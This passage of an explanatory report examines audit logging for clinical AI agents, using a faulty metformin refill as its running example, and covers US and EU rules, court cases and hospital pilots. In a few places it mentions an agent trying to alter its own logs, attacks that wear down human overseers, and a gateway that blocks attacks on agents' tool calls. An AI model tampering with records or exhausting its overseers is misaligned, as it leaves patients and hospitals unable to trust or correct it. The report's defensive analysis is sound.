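### The attempt to remove the criteria

These requirements were nearly removed in 2026. *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), an overview from the same office, then called ASTP/ONC, lists the tamper-resistance and audit-report criteria for removal as soon as the final rule took effect. The office proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including these.

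The office received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association argued that removing every privacy and security criterion could shift risk and cost from developers to providers, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. A hospital would have had to check for itself whether an EHR could detect an altered log, or negotiate for that feature in its contract.

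ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It removes 14 certification criteria and keeps those on privacy and security. ONC will reconsider its approach to the privacy and security criteria in later rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The next proposal could come before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

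The final rule removes a requirement that vendors of certified decision-support tools supply a kind of model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists what those cards covered, including the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and validation. A hospital investigating the refill agent would now depend on its contract for this information.

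Some agents may have to meet the logging criterion directly under an older requirement. Certified decision-support modules must also meet privacy and security criteria from January 2028, according to a summary by Alabama HIMSS, a branch of a health-technology association. The summary predates the final rule, but that rule kept the relevant framework. Whether the refill agent counts as such a module would depend on how its vendor supplies and certifies it.

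Certified connections may soon let agents do more than read data. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it plans to "move beyond read-only interactions" and mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to other software. If agents can write to charts through these connections, a log entry that gives only a category of data will be even less adequate.

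### FDA records and controlled drugs

The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to records that the agency's regulations require, such as those of a drug trial or a device manufacturer. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the organisation must keep the audit trail for as long as the record.

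An ordinary metformin refill does not fall under Part 11. If the patient were in a drug trial and the sponsor used her chart as evidence, Part 11 would cover the sponsor's trial records, but the FDA says in its guidance on using EHR data in trials that it does not intend to assess the hospital's EHR for compliance. Even where Part 11 applies, its audit-trail clause covers changes to records, not look-ups, so it would not require an entry for step 2.

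Part 11 leaves the choice of technology mostly open. For systems where the organisation does not control access, it suggests additional measures such as encryption and digital signatures.

The Drug Enforcement Administration has more specific rules for controlled drugs such as opioids. They require software to digitally sign the record of each electronic prescription and keep an audit trail of how the prescription was created, changed, signed and sent. Metformin is not a controlled drug, but a hospital that extended its refill agent to opioid painkillers would need to meet these rules.

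### Which clinical agents the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I.

Medical software is high-risk if a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must approve it. The current device rules generally require this approval for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The refill agent would probably be high-risk, even though a doctor approves each order, because she relies on its information to decide.

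| Agent | Probable status | Start of logging duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to renew metformin | High-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Ranks patients by urgency in an emergency department | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Decides for a public authority who is eligible for a health service | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluates doctors by how quickly they approve orders | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
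| Books appointments or transcribes visits | Usually not high-risk | None |

A product's legal classification depends more on its use than on its name. A transcription tool that starts to suggest treatments could become a medical device. A system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act can avoid high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people, but medical devices have no such exemption.

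In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the classification of medical software and changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Hospitals buying an agent now should ask the vendor which class it expects the product to fall into, and why.

### What the AI Act requires of a log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, so the refill agent's vendor would have to work out which events serve these purposes. The kidney result passed to the model is an obvious candidate.

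Articles 19 and 26 deal with retention. The vendor, as the provider, must keep the automatically generated logs under its control. The hospital, as the deployer, must keep those under its own. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. (Data-protection law can limit how long the hospital keeps them.)

Keeping logs for six months would be long enough for the refill patient, who fell ill after three weeks, but a patient who first complained a year later might find that both companies had lawfully deleted them. If the vendor hosts the agent, the hospital may have no logs of its own, which the contract should also address.

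None of these articles mentions hashes, signatures or blockchains, or requires a log to be immutable, so a vendor would be wrong to advertise a blockchain log as an AI Act requirement. The vendor could fairly argue that tamper evidence makes a log more useful for the purposes in Article 12, and the Act's general cybersecurity duties may also lead it to protect its logs. But the Act leaves the method open, and a hospital could choose write-protected storage or independent witnesses instead of a blockchain.

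### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, requires every EHR system it covers to include a standard logging component. For each access to the main kinds of patient data, or each group of accesses, the log must identify the health provider, the individual who opened the data, the categories of data, their origin and the time of access.

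These duties apply from 26 March 2029 to systems that handle patient summaries and electronic prescriptions, and from 26 March 2031 to those that handle laboratory results, medical images and discharge reports. In the refill case, the 2029 date would apply to the metformin order and the 2031 date to the eGFR results.

A category such as "laboratory results" would be enough, as in the American criteria. The required fields also fit poorly with an agent that reads a chart before any clinician is involved, because they are written for data opened by an individual. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt technical specifications that could resolve both problems.

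The regulation also applies directly to some agents. A medical device or high-risk AI system must meet the relevant logging requirements if its maker claims that it works with the EHR's standard components. Patients gain a right to see who has accessed their data, and this information must be available for at least three years after each access. The refill patient could then check the look-ups herself without waiting for a lawsuit.

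### Standards in development

Because Article 12 is general, vendors will look to technical standards for the details. Two have been in development. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

European standards are voluntary but can have legal effect. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A vendor can comply in another way, but must then show that its system meets those requirements. An international standard has this effect only if a European standards body adopts it and the Commission cites it.

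An individual Internet-Draft has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process, despite its official-looking format. Anyone can submit one, and publication does not mean that anyone at the IETF has endorsed it. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Adoption by a working group, as happened with the AIMS proposal on agent identity, shows interest but does not make a draft a standard.

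These drafts often use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. In an individual draft, even a "MUST" binds only those who choose to follow the draft. Mih's rule that a witness must refuse a checkpoint with an invalid proof is sensible, but a hospital would have to write it into a contract to enforce it. A buyer whose vendor claims to follow a draft should ask for the version number and a list of the optional parts the product includes.

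### Audit logs in malpractice cases

American courts have ordered hospitals to hand over EHR audit logs, usually called audit trails, when the logs might show what staff did. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial court ordered production because the log could show whether and when an attending physician had looked at an emergency patient's record. The request did not depend on a claim that anyone had tampered with the chart.

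A New York appeals court reached a similar result in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). The plaintiffs had asked for the log covering the period just after an operation. The court found that the log was likely to help show what care the patient received, and would also help the plaintiffs' lawyers check whether the hospital's records were complete and unaltered.

In both cases, the parties disputed access to the log, not its cryptography. The refill patient's lawyer would probably make the same kind of request, for the EHR's and the agent's logs for that Monday and any later changes to either. Other state courts may apply different tests, and a request for months of logs could fail where a narrower one would succeed.

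### What a hash adds to the evidence

A party can usually authenticate a log without a hash. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is. A hospital records manager could explain how the EHR creates entries, or a qualified person could certify that the system produces accurate results. The other side can still argue that the log is unreliable.

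Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data by a process of digital identification, which usually means comparing hashes. If the lawyer's copy of the agent's log has the same hash as the file on the hospital's server, nobody needs to call a witness just to prove that the copy is accurate. But the match does not show whether an administrator edited the server's file before it was copied.

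An outside checkpoint from the Monday of the refill covers that earlier period. If the log still matches it, the hospital has much better evidence that nobody changed the entries than its own employee's assurance. This helps most when the hospital relies on the log to defend itself. A patient relying on an entry that damages the hospital needs the checkpoint less, since the hospital is unlikely to have forged evidence against itself.

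A checkpoint can also help prove that evidence is missing. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence for a lawsuit, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. If the party destroyed the evidence to deprive the other side of it, the court can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. The checkpoint would make it hard for the hospital to deny that a deleted entry had existed, but it would not prove that the hospital intended to deprive the other side of it.

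Some laws favor records made with particular technologies. In Vermont, a record registered on a blockchain can be presumed authentic if a qualified person supplies a written declaration, but the statute explicitly excludes the truth of the contents from that presumption. The EU presumes that a timestamp's time is accurate and the data it covers is intact if the timestamp comes from a "qualified" provider, which meets set requirements under government supervision. A 2024 amendment created a similar status for electronic ledgers, but an ordinary public blockchain does not automatically qualify.

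A European hospital that wants this advantage can therefore get it from a qualified timestamping authority without using a blockchain.

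## What a log can do for patient safety

The refill agent's log could satisfy a court and still do nothing for the next patient. Anyone who presents such a log as a safety measure is relying on five premises:

1. The log records the relevant actions.
2. Nobody has altered the record.
3. Someone examines it in time.
4. That person can tell a wrong action from a right one.
5. The finding changes practice.

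Independent records support the first premise, and hashes with outside checkpoints support the second. Neither supports the other three. In the refill case, nobody read the log for three weeks, so even a perfect record couldn't have prevented the patient from getting the metformin.

### Four hospitals that logged their AI

MedLog's four clinical deployments give some idea of what a hospital can learn from records of AI use. Noori and colleagues logged these systems:

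| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about charts for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

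The clearest change in practice came in Bern, where a model called BEACON recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes. Clinicians had noticed frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did fall in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated set off alarms in that hour at about the same rate as those who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians.

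It is not known whether patients did better under the new rule, and the rule could delay the response to a real emergency. The pilot was part of a randomised trial that measures deaths within 28 days, but that trial tests BEACON's alerts, not the log.

The Bern log also exposed a fault in BEACON that nobody could see at the bedside. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours, the model's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so it rated patients without one as low-risk. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it excluded periods when key measurements were missing.

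This is similar to what went wrong with the refill, where an old kidney result also made a patient look safer than she was. If the hospital had compared the dates of the results its refill agent used with those of the newest results on file, it might have found the faulty look-up before anyone fell ill.

The other deployments revealed faults, but the published account describes no comparable change in practice. In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, perhaps because the training data contained few recovering patients. In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%.

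None of the four systems was an agent that chose its own steps. Noori and colleagues leave demonstrating MedLog on agents to future work.

### Whether these findings needed an immutable log

MedLog has little protection against tampering. Software sends messages to a collector through a write-only connection, and Noori and colleagues call for encryption and access controls. They describe no hash chain, signature or outside checkpoint, and they mention blockchain only as a possible way for institutions to exchange records.

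The Bern team also saved space by storing pointers to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying the values. If someone later changed a cell, the old log record would point to the new value, unless the database kept earlier versions. In the refill dispute, the lawyer could follow such a pointer and find a corrected result that the agent never saw.

The gains in Bern came from analysing the log. A hash chain would not have added to them, because staff who want fewer useless alarms have no motive to falsify their own data. Tamper protection becomes important when the people reading the log distrust the people keeping it, as a patient's lawyer does, or when an intruder may have reached it. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore decide who the log is for. If it mainly wants to find faults early, it may do better to spend the money on an analyst than on a blockchain.

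### Who has time to read it

The New York deployment produced far more records than people could read one by one:

- 2,914,264 records ÷ 244 days = about 11,900 records a day
- 11,900 records at one minute each = about 199 hours of reading a day
- 199 hours ÷ 8-hour shifts = about 25 people, weekends included

Checking every order from a prescribing agent is easier to justify than checking every prediction about a missed appointment, which is unnecessary. A prescribing agent would create several records for each order.

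Reading a random sample would reduce the work but could miss a fault that affects only a small group. Only 2,122 of the New York records were for evening appointments, so a random sample of 1,000 records would include fewer than one of them on average. The researchers found the fault by grouping the records by time of day and comparing the predictions with what happened.

Software can make such comparisons continuously. Noori and colleagues describe a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, that predicts which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, automated monitoring flagged a change in the results of one blood test, caused by a new testing kit introduced that March. Even after 18 months without a correction, only about 1% of patients would have had a predicted risk that was off by more than one percentage point.

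Automated monitoring can also raise false alarms. In Bern, software tracked how much BEACON's accuracy differed between men and women, and in early February 2026 the difference crossed the warning threshold. It soon fell again, and the researchers think the spike probably reflected the small number of patients in each period. Over the whole pilot, BEACON still scored lower for women (0.81) than for men (0.87) on circulatory failure, where 0.5 would be chance.

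Finding a single bad record is harder than finding a pattern, because bad records are rare. In the Hearsay experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. If 12 of New York's 11,900 daily records were wrong and a language model screened them at those rates, it would flag about 600 records a day, six of them wrong. Staff would need ten hours a day to read the flagged records and would still miss the other six errors. The rates for clinical records may be quite different, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 119 false alarms a day.

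Improper chart access is hard to screen for because most look-ups are legitimate. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a physician who used his valid access to a shared EHR to search for newborn boys, then offered their parents circumcisions at his private practice. Any one of those look-ups might have resembled ordinary care. Software could have flagged the run of searches, but it would also have needed data showing that he wasn't treating the babies. According to Mondaq's *First monetary penalties issued under Ontario's health privacy law*, the hospital withdrew his privileges after patients complained and it investigated.

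### Recognising a wrong action

A reviewer who opens the right record at the right time may still misjudge it. In the Vietnamese pilot, a study clinician assessed alerts as they arrived. Noori and colleagues report that the clinician confirmed eight alerts for one patient as severe disease. The clinician dismissed five others, or marked them as uncertain, less than six hours before the patient's condition became severe. Those five looked right only after the illness had progressed. More than 20 other alerts for this patient were false, so the clinician had good reason to be sceptical.

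The log could not show how often the model missed a deterioration. It recorded an entry only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so it had no entry for a patient who worsened without an alert.

The San Diego researchers checked whether the language model was consistent. Their software asked it the same question seven times and took the majority answer. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about signs of infection. Disagreement is a useful warning because at least one of the answers must be wrong. But the model can also repeat the same error every time, so agreement is weaker evidence. For example, if the refill agent's look-up always returned the older kidney result, the model could answer "54" all seven times.

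The record of the refill would also look routine to a hurried reader. To see the error, the reader has to compare the result the model received with the newest one in the chart. A computer can make that comparison for every refill before the order leaves the hospital.

### Checks before the action

Real-time monitoring might not have been fast enough to stop the refill. The agent obtained the approval at 09:15:58, and the order went out 44 seconds later. A reviewer who received an alert would have had less than a minute to open the chart, find the newer result and cancel the order.

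Requiring the order to pass a check before it is sent avoids this race. Nian and colleagues tested a program called Aegis, which sits between an agent's model and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis scans it and applies the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, so checking first is fast enough for practical use. The results are weaker evidence that the checks catch harmful calls, because the researchers built Aegis themselves, used a curated set of attacks and ran no clinical tests. Even if those attacks were typical, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

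If the refill agent handled 1,000 refills a day in a hospital and made five tool calls for each, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would interrupt 60 calls a day. Staff who must clear that many false alarms may start clearing them without looking.

Aegis would probably have allowed the metformin order, since nothing in it resembles an attack. The hospital also needs a clinical rule that checks the patient's eGFR, using a value the gateway fetches itself. That rule would stop only metformin orders for patients with poor kidney function. Someone has to write, test and update a rule for every other drug.

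Hospitals can also limit what an agent is allowed to do. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss "progressive autonomy", in which a system starts under mandatory human oversight and automatically loses freedom after a security event. A hospital could extend this to clinical errors. If pharmacists rejected two of the refill agent's orders in one day, the agent could lose its permission to send orders until someone found the cause.

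The same report recommends saving checkpoints of an agent's memory so that operators can return it to an earlier state. This helps if the agent has stored a wrong fact about a patient, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. The hospital can cancel a prescription only until the patient collects it. Metformin refills are seldom urgent, so the hospital could hold each order for two hours while a second program checks it against the patient's chart.

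| Measure | Effect on the refill | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log afterwards | None for this patient | The first patient affected by any fault has no protection |
| Checking the latest eGFR before sending | The gateway blocks the order | The order carries a risk that no rule covers |
| Letting the agent handle only patients whose latest eGFR is above 45 | A clinician handles the request from the start | The clinician also overlooks the new result |
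| Holding the order for two hours | A second check can cancel it | The second check uses the same faulty look-up |

The three preventive measures still need a log. As Nian and colleagues argue, there must be an explanation for any blocked action and a trace of any allowed one. If the gateway blocks the metformin, the patient and her doctor will want to know why. The hospital also needs to count how often the gateway wrongly blocks orders.

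### The note-taker that joined a hospital meeting

A log may help little once information has left the hospital. One example is the AI note-taker that joined an Ontario hospital's meeting in 2024. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario gives an official account in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

A former physician still had the meeting invitation in his calendar when he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024. On 23 September, the tool joined unannounced an online meeting where liver specialists discussed patients. The hospital found out from the summary the tool emailed afterwards.

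Each step was probably routine for the software involved. The link was genuine, the tool followed it, and the summary went to invited people. A meeting log could have shown only that another participant had joined. But the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy. The organiser had never removed him from the invitation, and the hospital had not approved the tool. A reviewer would have needed to know about the policy and the physician's departure to recognise the log entry as a breach.

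The hospital could not fully reverse the disclosure. It asked the 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

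Most of the useful remedies apply before a meeting starts. The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant, and an audit of whether departing staff lose access to calendar invitations. The hospital also blocked tools such as Otter.ai on its own network, but this would probably not have kept the tool out of this meeting, because it ran from a former employee's account outside the hospital.

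### Deterrence, learning and responsibility

Defenders of logging can reply that it is useful even when it does not stop each error as it happens, because people may behave better if they know the system records them. Access controls and the risk of discovery did not stop the Ontario physician's searches, but this one case does not show that logging fails to deter, because nobody can count the doctors who were tempted and held back. Mondaq describes his case as the first in which the commissioner used a new power to impose monetary penalties. The prospect of a penalty may make others more worried about discovery.

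A log is more likely to deter the people who build and run an agent than the agent itself, which has no licence or salary to lose. Some agents may respond to a log by trying to change it, as investigators found in July's attack on Hugging Face. A vendor that expects outsiders to read the log has a reason to test its agent's look-ups before a hospital uses them.

There is better evidence that logs help organizations learn. Bern changed its alarm rule because of what it found in its log, though the log covered a prediction model and not an agent. The Ontario hospital rewrote its training and policy after the breach, but it learned of the problem from the tool's email. Organizations may also learn less if managers reward low numbers of recorded errors. Noori and colleagues warn that developers could then reduce recorded adverse events by narrowing what they log.

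Logs can help establish who did what, but they are weaker evidence of why. In Bern, doctors ordered a blood test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of control periods. The timestamps can't show whether the alarms prompted the extra tests or the doctors noticed the same deterioration themselves.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents take part. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of requests behind it. For cases where the logs are missing, Nian and colleagues also describe a method in which each agent leaves a hidden statistical signal in the text it writes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, the figure fell to between 22% and 24%. A correct result would identify only the software that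 wrote the metformin order, so the hospital and its vendors could still dispute who was at fault.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

A certified or "immutable" log does not show that an agent is safe, though a hospital board may take it that way. In Bern, a hash chain over the records would have passed every check while BEACON gave low scores to patients who were about to deteriorate. A board whose monthly report shows "100% of log entries verified" should also ask for a figure such as how many refills were based on an out-of-date result.

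A log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. The log shows Dr Ortiz's name beside the approval, with a time accurate to the second. The person who set up the faulty look-up months earlier may not appear at all, so an investigator who starts from the log will naturally start with Dr Ortiz.

The Vietnamese pilot shows how unfair such a reading can be. Its software classed an alert as "ignored" if the clinician did not interact with it. Alerts about the sickest patients were more likely to be ignored in this sense, which looks damning in a log. Noori and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations, including alert fatigue and deterioration that was already so obvious that the alert added nothing.

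They also cite the FDA's view that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI. If that is right, a hospital that has a doctor approve hundreds of orders a day is asking her to take responsibility for checks she has no time to make. Attackers may also exploit this. Bengio and colleagues describe Google DeepMind research on attacks that target human overseers, partly by wearing down their attention to each approval.

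The hospital can make the record fairer by logging its own decisions along with the doctor's. The log would then include who configured the look-up, who accepted a rule check that relied on the agent's value, and how many approvals Dr Ortiz had to handle that morning.
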